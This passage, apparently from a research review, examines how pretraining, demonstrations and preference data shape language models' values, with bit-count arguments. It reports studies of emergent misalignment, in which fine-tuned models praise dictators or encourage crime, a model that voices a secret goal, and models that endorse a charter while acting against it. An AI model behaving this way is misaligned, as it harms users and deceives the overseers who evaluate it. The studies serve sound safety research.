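|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closest to moderates and low-income people. The tuned model was closest to liberals and high-income people, but it was further from every group in the table than the base model was. This seems to be because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approving of Joe Biden, where any real group would be divided.

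Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest in opinion to the tuned models resemble the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, though they don't claim that the contractors caused the shift. OpenAI's tuning mixed demonstrations with comparisons, so the shift can't be attributed to the comparisons alone. AI21's tuned model kept much the same profile as the base models, which suggests that tuning doesn't always push models in the same political direction and that the data matters.

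Bhatia and colleagues ran a cleaner test of comparisons. They had a large Qwen model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts on their topics, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supportive reply was always the chosen one in one version of the dataset and always the rejected one in the other. They then tuned models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on WildChat. The table gives the results for Llama-3-3B in percentage points.

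| Topic | Rise in support when supportive replies win: PPO / DPO / SimPO | Rise in opposition when opposing replies win: PPO / DPO / SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −1 / 84 / 43 | 1 / 90 / 0 |
| Climate change action | 5 / 44 / 24 | 4 / 57 / 2 |
| Immigration | 0 / 53 / 15 | 8 / 46 / 2 |
| Death penalty | 0 / 30 / −1 | 14 / 81 / −1 |

The two versions of the dataset contain the same text. Anyone who had the pairs could reproduce all 9,453 labels from a single bit indicating whether the supportive reply always wins or always loses. With DPO, that bit determined whether the model ended up mostly in favour of abortion or mostly against it. The replies also contain detailed information about how each position is expressed, but this information is the same in both versions.

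Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between algorithms to their objectives. PPO penalises drift from the starting model, and SimPO stops pushing once the chosen reply leads by a fixed margin. However, the researchers also ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, following earlier recommendations for each method. The higher rate may explain part of DPO's larger effect, but it doesn't explain all the differences, since on the ordinary UltraFeedback data SimPO moved the climate answers far more than DPO did.

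The effect of DPO still depended on the starting model. When the preferred replies opposed climate action, DPO raised opposition to it by 57 points in Llama-3-3B but by only 8 in Qwen3-4B. When the preferred replies were written to support racism, support for it fell by 7 points in Llama-3-3B. Either Llama's earlier training had made it resistant to that position, or the Qwen model that wrote the replies had argued for it weakly.

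### What a questionnaire measures

These studies mostly record the opinions models state when asked, and the format of the question seems to affect the answer. Small changes of wording may not matter much, since Santurkar and colleagues reworded their prompts and reordered the options without changing their main results. But when a multiple-choice question included an option to refuse, the tuned models chose it as rarely as 1% to 2% of the time, even though developers had encouraged them to avoid taking sides. In Bhatia's open-ended format, models trained on WildChat gave neutral answers to a large share of the questions. The models are different, but it seems that a list of options can lead a model to state an opinion it would otherwise decline to give.

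Instructions also have a large effect. Murthy and colleagues told commercial models from 2025 to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both, as the psychologists had told their human subjects. The instructions changed the models' trade-offs much more than people's, and only the weight on giving true information followed the human pattern across the three instructions. A single sentence in the prompt can therefore change a measured value more than the choice of training data might, so it is hard to say which setting reflects the model's own values.

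A base model's values are also hard to measure because it has no single speaker. Suppose it continues a question about gun control half the time as a hunter and half the time as a campaigner against guns. The average of its answers is a moderate position that none of them expressed. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to each question to get the base models to answer at all. Some of the early drift they measured during supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from the model learning to answer as one respondent, and only the rest from a change in that respondent's views.

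Tuning might select a consistent character, which would need few bits, or it might settle each topic separately. Santurkar and colleagues measured how often a model's closest demographic group on one topic was also its closest group overall, and found 56% for the davinci base model and 58% for text-davinci-003. The tuned model's answers on religion were closest to those of conservatives, although its answers elsewhere were liberal. These results are only weak evidence against a single coherent persona, because the scores for neighbouring groups were so close, such as 0.721 for liberals and 0.711 for the very liberal, that small errors could change which group came first.

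A model's stated values may also differ from its conduct. A model that refuses to discuss immigration counts as neutral, yet it could slant a summary of an immigration bill. A preference for the word "freedom" over "love" is even further from anything a user would notice. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether answers to multiple-choice questions predict what a model does in conversation. Google DeepMind's comparison did measure conduct, but it tested refusals, cheating and similar behaviour, not what Gemini favours on a contested question.

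### How much belongs to each stage

Only one of these studies gives a percentage for the base model's share. In an earlier analysis of ten reward models, Christian and other colleagues found that the base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked tokens. The remaining 73% includes the effects of the comparisons, the training method, the model's size and chance.

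The share of variation among reward models that the base model explains depends on the preference data. The share will be larger when the comparisons in that data rarely disagree about values, as seems to be the case with UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data. Similarly, genes explain more of the variation in height in a population whose members all eat equally well.

Results on Bhatia's synthetic data are at the opposite extreme. Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B were each trained with DPO on both versions of the dataset, and the outcome of each run is the change in support minus the change in opposition. On immigration, the outcomes are 0.55 and −0.52 for Llama, and 0.58 and −0.40 for Qwen. The direction of the labels accounts for about 99% of the variation among these four numbers. On climate action it accounts for about 91%, and the base model and its interaction with the labels account for the rest.

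With the data that developers ordinarily use, the evidence suggests that the earlier training stages shape a model's values more than preference training does. Demonstrations produced the largest shifts in stated stances, up to 38 points on immigration against 18 for ordinary preference comparisons. Base models also differed in what they ranked highly and in how they weighed honesty against kindness, and these differences remained after training on tens of thousands of comparisons. But those comparisons contained little information about values. Comparisons that consistently favour one side can reverse a stance with fewer than 10,000 labels, at least when a developer trains with DPO at a high learning rate.

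The share credited to the base model may also reflect more than pretraining text. Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in architecture, tokenization, the ordinary writing they learned from and any assistant-like material their developers included. None of these studies changed only one of these factors, so isolating the effect of the text would take experiments that alter the training text itself.

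## Experiments that change conduct by changing the training text

Researchers can test how training text affects a model's conduct by changing only the text and keeping the model and training method fixed. They have done this at the end of training, with a few thousand examples on one narrow subject, and before post-training, with millions or billions of added tokens about how AI systems behave.

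### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or encouraging people to commit crimes. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected and 6% on 48 questions that they registered in advance. As a control, Betley's team tuned on the vulnerable code presented as material for a security course, and the broad change largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical in the two datasets, so the difference must come from what the request implies about why someone would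 write it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with other topics. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight topics, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but tuning it on the correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

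Different teams use different judges and questions, so only large gaps between models mean much. Turner and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Wang's team, found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a 40% rate of misaligned answers in a model with 14 billion. Nadaf tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on Betley's code and got a rate of only 1.8% to 5.2%. The control, tuned on the security-course framing, gave misaligned answers at least as often, 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The difference between the two versions, which defines the effect in GPT-4o, may therefore need a larger model.

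Prior safety training made little difference to the effect of supervised tuning. Wang and colleagues got similar results with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. They also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded bad answers. This changed the model's conduct too, and the effect was substantially stronger in the helpful-only version of o3-mini. We would expect this difference if a reward can only reinforce what a model already produces.

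Researchers produced the bad data in these experiments by telling language models to answer badly. When Wang's team instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers written by people, such as vulnerable functions from public code, fewer than 1% of the model's answers were misaligned, excluding versions that had become incoherent.

### How many bits such a dataset holds

If each of the 6,000 coding answers has 200 tokens at 3 bits per token, the dataset holds 3.6 million bits. If the model can compress each answer to 76 bits, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did with maths examples, the dataset holds about 460,000 bits.

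The information about conduct must be far smaller than the total information in the dataset. In Wang's experiments, GPT-4o wrote the questions and the wrong answers, and the researchers tuned GPT-4o on them. By the data-processing inequality, the answers can contain no more information about what the researchers wanted than their instructions to GPT-4o did, which is about 900 bits if the instructions were 300 tokens long. The rest of the information in the dataset comes from GPT-4o's own knowledge of what bad advice looks like and from random sampling. Someone who already has both the correct and the subtly wrong answers needs only one bit to identify which set the model was trained on.

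The size of the change to the model separately limits how much information fine-tuning can supply. Turner's team produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. Nadaf's Qwen model has internal vectors of 5,120 numbers, and a rank-1 adapter on a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix would have 10,240 parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it could hold at most about 160,000 bits. At the 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured, it would hold 20,000 to 35,000 bits.

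Wang's team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a small share of inputs. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model read pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after tuning on wrong answers and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. In pretraining text, the feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Strengthening this one feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the tuned models suppressed them.

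Naming one feature out of 2.1 million takes 21 bits, and setting its strength takes a few more. This count excludes the autoencoder itself, which someone with the model and its training text could rebuild at considerable expense. For someone who already has the model and the autoencoder, a few dozen bits are enough to specify a broad change in conduct.

### Why so few bits point to selection

None of the coding answers mentions dictators, medicine or money. Specifying a consistent pattern of bad answers on each of those subjects from scratch would take a great deal of information that the dataset doesn't contain, so the connection between flawed code and harmful advice must come from the model's prior. If the prior treated each subject independently, training on 6,000 coding examples would have left the model's answers on the other subjects unchanged.

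Nadaf's model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts before tuning, so the prior probability p of such an answer was probably below 1 in 130. Selecting this behaviour took log₂(1/p) bits, which was therefore probably more than 7, but even 30 bits would be tiny compared with any of the datasets here.

Nadaf looked for the selected behaviour in the model before any harmful tuning. He had the model read the same response after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. By comparing its internal activity in the two readings, he found a small set of directions that were largely shared across four unrelated subjects, including code. One tuning run normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Blocking those directions throughout the run reduced the rate to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no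 effect. Adding the directions to the untuned model raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

Blocking the directions prevented the spread, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf extracted the directions from an instruction-tuned model, so it is unclear whether they came from pretraining.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of persona features they found in four open models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for those most strongly related to the features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did. The model seems to learn the character from the web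 text, while the question-and-answer examples train it to play that character as the assistant.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Every example in a training set of bad medical advice fits two rules equally well. One is to give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise, and the other is to give bad advice about everything. The data contain no information about which rule is right, so the choice between them depends on the prior and the training method.

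*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict the broad effect. A reader's comment on the related forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, suggests that the general rule is easier to learn because a change of personality shifts the output whatever the input is, while a conditional rule requires the model to learn how the output depends on the input. The narrow rule is the broad one plus a condition, so its description length is greater unless the prior already contains a character who is reckless only about medicine.

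In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a run that fitted the training data about as well and behaved better elsewhere. They also report that a model's internal activity on a test question before any narrow tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, whether the activity came from the pretrained or the instruction-tuned version.

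### How much bad data it takes, and how easily it reverses

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in a dataset of fixed size. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) or 75% of the coding answers (4,500 examples) were bad. The toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the answers (300 examples) were bad, a level at which the tests detected no misalignment. They don't treat these figures as minimums, since other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions.

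About 140 examples undid most of the broad misalignment that 6,000 had caused in GPT-4o, even when they came from another subject. The same team tuned the misaligned model on secure code, and after 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. Selection would predict this, since the ordinary assistant was far more probable than the harmful character to begin with.

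Two later findings suggest the reversal is less complete than it looked. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few aligned examples removed the misalignment almost at once, but traced most of this effect to the length of the responses. With lengths equalised, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Nadaf edited a tuned model's weights to try to remove the tendency, but in the sharpest case it returned after the same amount of bad data as without the edit. A model that passes the tests after a short repair may therefore still have the underlying tendency.

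### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, develop this line of thought into a general account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. The idea is not new, as they acknowledge, but it is useful because it predicts how training will change the Assistant. Training on an output y for an input x should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x.

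A small calculation shows how this would explain Betley's control. Suppose the model considers only two possible authors for the code, a competent helper and a saboteur, and gives the saboteur a prior probability of one in a million, so the saboteur starts about 20 bits behind. If a saboteur is ten times as likely as a helper to write insecure code unprompted, each example supplies log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, in favour of the saboteur, and six examples make the odds about even. If the user asked for insecure code, both authors would be equally likely to write it, so each example supplies log₂ 1, or zero bits, and even 6,000 examples do not change the odds.

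Developers can use this effect on purpose. Marks and colleagues describe inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly request the bad behaviour in the training prompt. A model fine-tuned this way on the same insecure code does not become broadly misaligned.

The ideal learner in the calculation would have settled almost entirely on the saboteur after a dozen examples. GPT-4o needed thousands, and even then it gave misaligned answers to only a minority of questions.

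Other evidence for the account has less to do with bad behaviour. Training a model to use archaic names for birds makes it more likely to say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. When the Anthropic researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave its goal as making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it.

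Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The main open question is whether something other than the Assistant character, such as the underlying model's goals, also drives an AI system's behaviour.

### Rival explanations

Several groups doubt that a harmful character explains emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the untuned model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the harmful training data. After tuning, prompts closer to that data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This pattern did not appear when a system prompt told a model to be evil. They conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization to similar inputs.

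Li's team also rewrote the datasets from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same. The rate of misalignment was 52.5% lower on average in the code format. A change in character shouldn't depend so much on format. Tuning on insecure code also shifted a model's internal activity in a very different direction from tuning on bad medical advice, with a cosine similarity near zero. This seems to conflict with Nadaf's shared directions, but he measured those in an untuned model reading about reckless and careful speakers, while Li's team measured theirs in models after harmful tuning.

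The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20, averaged the harmfulness within each group, and showed the layer of the network where the relationship was strongest. Still, harm that fades with distance is hard to explain as a complete switch of character. It is easier to explain if the model adopts a character more readily in contexts like those it trained on.

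The argument from bits holds under either explanation. The similarities that Li's team measured existed in the model before harmful tuning, so the earlier training supplied them. A few bits can have broad effects because the prior links many situations, whether through characters, similarities between prompts, or both.

Other researchers agree that harmful tuning changes the character but describe the change differently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that it makes the Assistant darker and also damages the model's ability to portray distinct characters. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tuned a Qwen model on six harmful subjects. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI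 systems. A single villainous character would not obviously identify as aligned unless it was lying.

Narrow tuning may also differ from ordinary post-training in its effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment. Their internal activity on the first few tokens of unrelated web text revealed the subject of the tuning data. The researchers suspect overfitting, because all the examples in such a dataset share one theme, and mixing in pretraining text mostly removed the traces. Commercial post-training covers many subjects at once, so it might select a character less abruptly.

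### Adding text about AI systems to pretraining

If a model learns its characters from its training text, changing that text should change the characters. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents (roughly 5.5 billion tokens), such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

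The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the 2,671 questions based on articles, with about 2,800 documents per question. The other 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
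|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the models learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so a model could do well on either by learning that AI systems in such stories choose the responsible option.

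As with Bhatia's reversed comparisons, the information about values is a tiny fraction of the information in the text. At 3 bits per token, each set of synthetic documents contains about 16 billion bits, but the two sets differ mainly in whether the AI in them behaves well.

Adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than adding examples of AI behaving badly or removing discussion of AI. Ordinary web text may already have contained so many stories of dangerous AI that more made little difference. The researchers note that their good documents often describe an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered text contains hardly any such decisions.

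Every model then received the same post-training, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained with good examples 9%. Most of the benefit of the good examples therefore remained. The model trained with bad examples ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, so the effect of the bad examples did not last.

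The benefit probably lasted partly because the safety examples in the post-training data mainly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI, and so supplied few bits on the questions in the test. The experiment used small models, multiple-choice answers and one training run for each version, and did not include reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

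Adding the good documents at the end of base training worked nearly as well as spreading them throughout. The rate after post-training was 15.2% with 500 million tokens added at the end and 13.2% with 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout. A developer could therefore train a finished base model further on such text.

### Documents that describe the intended values

Several developers have tried this last approach, which researchers call alignment midtraining. They train a base model on documents that describe the values it should have, often with the reasons for them, before teaching it to act as an assistant. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some reason to expect this to work. A model trained on many statements describing an assistant called Pangolin as answering in German did so itself when told to be Pangolin, although it had seen no demonstrations of this behavior.

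The most severe test is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used documents about an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. In one version, clerks follow a Charter that ranks crews by qualifications and by how little work they have had, and never mentions price. In the other, clerks choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one version or the other, then gave it some instruction tuning and 8,192 example assignments. In every example, the crew the Charter favored was also the cheapest.

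Those examples contain no information about which motive is right, so the documents determined which one each model followed. On new cases where the motives conflicted, the model trained on documents about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about price chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents reduced Charter-following from 90% to 13%. In the opposite experiment, choosing the cheapest crew fell less, from 92% to 46%, perhaps because a preference for low prices already appears in ordinary pretraining text, while the Charter was new. If each contradictory example only indicates which of the two motives to follow, the 164 examples supplied at most 164 bits about the motive.

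The model trained with 2% contradictory examples still described and endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only interviewed it would have missed the change in its conduct.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether training on documents can teach a model to apply a value in situations that fine-tuning never covers. The Charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples covered only five. On the other two, training on the documents raised the rate of correct decisions from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank in both models when the documents gave general descriptions of those two clauses instead of worked examples. In a similar test with an invented programming language, models followed the rules covered only in the documents less often as fine-tuning continued.

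Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. With a Gemma 4 model, training on the Charter gave an advantage of 34 points after fine-tuning on supervised examples, and 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the Charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues summarise mixed results from developers and other groups. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) found that training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour when the model was tested as an agent in new situations, and that the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) found that documents can determine how a model generalises from later examples. OpenAI's researchers found that such effects tended to disappear during training on reasoning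 and brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests. *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026) reports benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure.

Baines's team mostly used one run per condition and suspects that large developers have better methods. If Anthropic's later training supported the values in the documents, *Teaching Claude Why* also differs from the team's contradiction test in an important way.

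### Tokens and effects compared

Percentages from such different tests are hard to compare, but odds put them on a common scale. The last column below is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the odds changed, so one bit means the odds doubled or halved.

| What the researchers added | Tokens | Change in the measured rate | Shift in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about well-behaved AI, before post-training | 5.5 billion | Misaligned choices 45% → 9% | 3.0 bits |
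| The same documents, after post-training | 5.5 billion | Misaligned choices 34% → 9% | 2.4 bits |
| Charter documents, clauses without fine-tuning examples | 190 million | Correct decisions 19% → 53% | 2.3 bits |
| 164 examples contradicting the Charter | 45,000 to 80,000 | Charter choices 90% → 13% | 5.9 bits |

The contradictory examples shifted the odds more than any of the documents did, using 2,000 to 4,000 times fewer tokens than the Charter documents. Betley's dataset was also small, at perhaps 1.2 million tokens of code, and had a large effect.

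The comparison gives fine-tuning an advantage, because the 164 examples had the same format as the test, while the documents had to affect decisions in a format they never used. The documents also taught the model the Charter, which the examples were too few to do. Even the model's weak performance on the two clauses without examples depended on having read about them.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the method to values towards animals. It cites 2025 work by Ji and others showing that behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust to further tuning than behaviour learned in fine-tuning. Baines's results suggest that this robustness may not extend to behaviour learned from documents added late, at least when later examples directly contradict them.

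*Alignment Pretraining* also tested whether training its models on billions of tokens about well-behaved AI would prevent emergent misalignment when they were later fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data. It reports that the training did not prevent it.

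## What the bit counts imply about the source of a model's values

The bit counts suggest an argument about where a model's values come from:

1. The comparisons that developers collect supply few bits.
2. A tuned model's conduct is rich, and describing it from scratch would take many more bits than that.
3. A model can't contain more information than its sources supplied.
4. So most of the content of its conduct came from somewhere other than the comparisons.
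5. Pretraining is by far the largest other source, so most of the content came from pretraining.

After an allowance for noise, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons carry 280,000 to 510,000 bits. That is negligible next to the trillions of bits in pretraining text, but it may be more than a description of human values needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested in a 2024 comment that a very powerful system might need a few tens of thousands of bits in its preferences to deliver what people want. He used 13,333 as an example and added that anything between a hundred and a billion would pose about the same problem. If 13,333 is roughly right, Meta's labels carry at least 20 times as many bits as that description. The total alone therefore can't rule out that the labels supplied the model's values. A better reason for doubt is that most of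 the labels concerned other things, such as length, tone, or which of two unsafe replies was less bad.

Rich behavior can also have a short description. A program of a few hundred characters can print the digits of π forever, and a model can write ten million considerate replies that differ only because the users asked for different things. As with task complexity, the shortest description of the behavior is long when written from scratch but may take only a few dozen bits given a pretrained model. The claim about richness is therefore true only for descriptions written from scratch.

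The limit on what a model can contain applies to information about people's preferences, but training also gets bits from random starting weights, a random order of examples and random sampling. These bits could determine a trait that neither the text nor the labelers did.

The last step argues by elimination but leaves out the demonstrations, which came to about 17 million bits for Llama 2 and over a billion for Olmo 3. Other models wrote many of the demonstrations in recent datasets, so some of what looks like post-training content comes from those models' own pretraining and tuning. The size of the pretraining text is also weak evidence that it supplied the model's values, since most of its bits specify wording and facts. Experiments that changed the pretraining text and held the rest of training fixed support the step much better than the bit counts do.

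### Content and choice

Even if all five steps hold, they concern only the content of a model's conduct. Suppose a reader borrows a 100,000-word novel from a library of a million books. The request takes 20 bits, and the novel's text takes around 400,000. The author supplied nearly all the content, but the reader alone chose this novel over a gardening manual. A reader who wanted a book that the library lacked would have to write it, which corresponds to teaching.

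Bhatia's reversed comparisons show the same split in a language model. One bit determined which side of the abortion question the model took, but it contained none of the arguments the model could then give. So labelers can decide what a model favours while supplying only a few bits.

Labelers may also have decided very little, because the prior from pretraining can determine most of the outcome. Suppose a model could adopt any of a million distinct characters. If all were equally likely, picking one would take about 20 bits. If the pretraining text has already given the helpful character a probability of 1 in 4, labelers need to supply only 2 bits, because the text has supplied the other 18. If the text has instead given that character a probability of one in a billion, labelers have to supply about 30 bits, 10 more than if all the characters were equally likely.

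In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the same arithmetic to argue that a system much smarter than people could learn from less evidence than people need. Each bit that a learner couldn't already predict can eliminate at most half of the probability it gives to the remaining hypotheses, and he considers this a very generous limit. A strong learner may therefore need few bits to settle on a good character, or on one that nobody intended.

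### Knowing, specifying and caring

If pretraining supplies most of the content of a model's values, people who expected it to be very hard to tell a machine what humans value may have been wrong about where the difficulty lies. The dispute over this goes back to Yudkowsky's 2007 parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is inside a burning building asks for her to be further from its centre. The device could satisfy the request by throwing her out of the building. The user also wanted her alive and unburned, and each condition they add leaves out others.

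Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have made this problem easier than MIRI's researchers expected. He distinguishes three things that people often confuse. A system understands human values if it could predict what people would approve of. People have specified those values if they have a function they can query for the value of any outcome. A system cares about the values if it acts to achieve them. Understanding isn't enough for specification, because a system that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent.

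Barnett's claim is about specification. He estimates that GPT-4 judges whether outcomes are good or bad with close to the accuracy of an average person. It gives its judgments in answers people can read, and it generally does what users intend instead of what they literally said. He cites Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, who wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Soares also gave a talk about the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett concludes that MIRI expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make a system care about them, and that it should now think alignment somewhat easier than it did. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that making a system care is easy.

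Yudkowsky rejects this reading of the history in a comment under the post. He says he always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements well. In his view, the complexity of values matters because all of it has to enter the system's preferences, which makes an already shaky process more dangerous than if only one bit had to go in. In the 2024 comment, he adds that his parable doesn't establish how hard this transfer would be. The parable is compatible with people doing it by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. It shows only that somebody has to put the values into the system's preferences, and that the system's knowledge of what people want doesn't do this.

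Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, disputes that a short description settles anything. A commenter had summarised Barnett's position as the view that a very short program, which calls GPT and asks it what is good, points to human values. Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate. Bensinger replies that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up what is good is about as short, and nobody thinks it solves part of the problem. He says someone would have to show a specific way to use the model's answers.

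The phone call shows that brevity is not enough, but it is less convincing as a comparison with training. A stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a developer can query a model millions of times. The developer can also tune the same network that holds the knowledge, so a few bits change how the network uses that knowledge. When a language model answers a question about the burning building, giving that answer is also how it acts. Several replies in the discussion make this point, noting that current models carry out instructions sensibly as well as understanding them.

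Yudkowsky's supporters can argue that beliefs might be easier to instil than preferences. A false belief about chemistry or people worsens a model's predictions in many places, so training on trillions of tokens keeps correcting it. A wrong preference need not worsen any prediction, so it is corrected only by the bits that developers aim at conduct. Developers choose the loss and can penalise bad conduct as directly as bad predictions, but only when that conduct appears in training.

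Another commenter under Barnett's post frames the issue as one of relative complexity. The better a model represents the world, the fewer bits it takes to point to any goal, whether or not people want that goal. If pointing to the intended goal takes 30 bits and pointing to a rival that fits the training data equally well takes 25, the rival is 2⁵, or 32, times as probable under the prior. That ratio stays the same if a better model cuts both figures by ten bits. On this view, needing fewer bits to specify the intended goal helps only if the number falls by more than it does for rival goals.

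Both sides accept that pretraining supplies the knowledge. They disagree about whether a small number of further bits turns that knowledge into a lasting preference. One commenter who sides with MIRI grants that current models care about people's preferences, but asks whether they would still do so in unfamiliar situations and under much stronger optimisation. Someone replying to Yudkowsky asks at what level of capability he expects misread wishes to start causing trouble. Without an answer, good conduct from today's models can't be evidence for or against his view. The bit counts support Barnett on how much information it takes to describe ordinary good conduct to a pretrained model, but they are not evidence about what happens at untested levels of capability.

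### Whether pretraining avoids the cost or pays it earlier

A later exchange concerns the total number of bits. Nayebi (2025), in *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, treats alignment as a conversation. N agents, some of them people and some of them AI systems, start with different beliefs and exchange messages until they approximately agree about M values. He proves that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

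M × N² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the disagreement they will tolerate. With 1,000 values, two agents and a tolerance of one in 1,000, this comes to about 40,000 bits, multiplied by a constant that the formula leaves open. The agents in the proof are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so real systems can't escape the bound by reasoning better. Nayebi concludes that nobody can align a system to all human values, and that developers should choose a small set. His own proposal has five objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to people and a working off switch above performance on the task.

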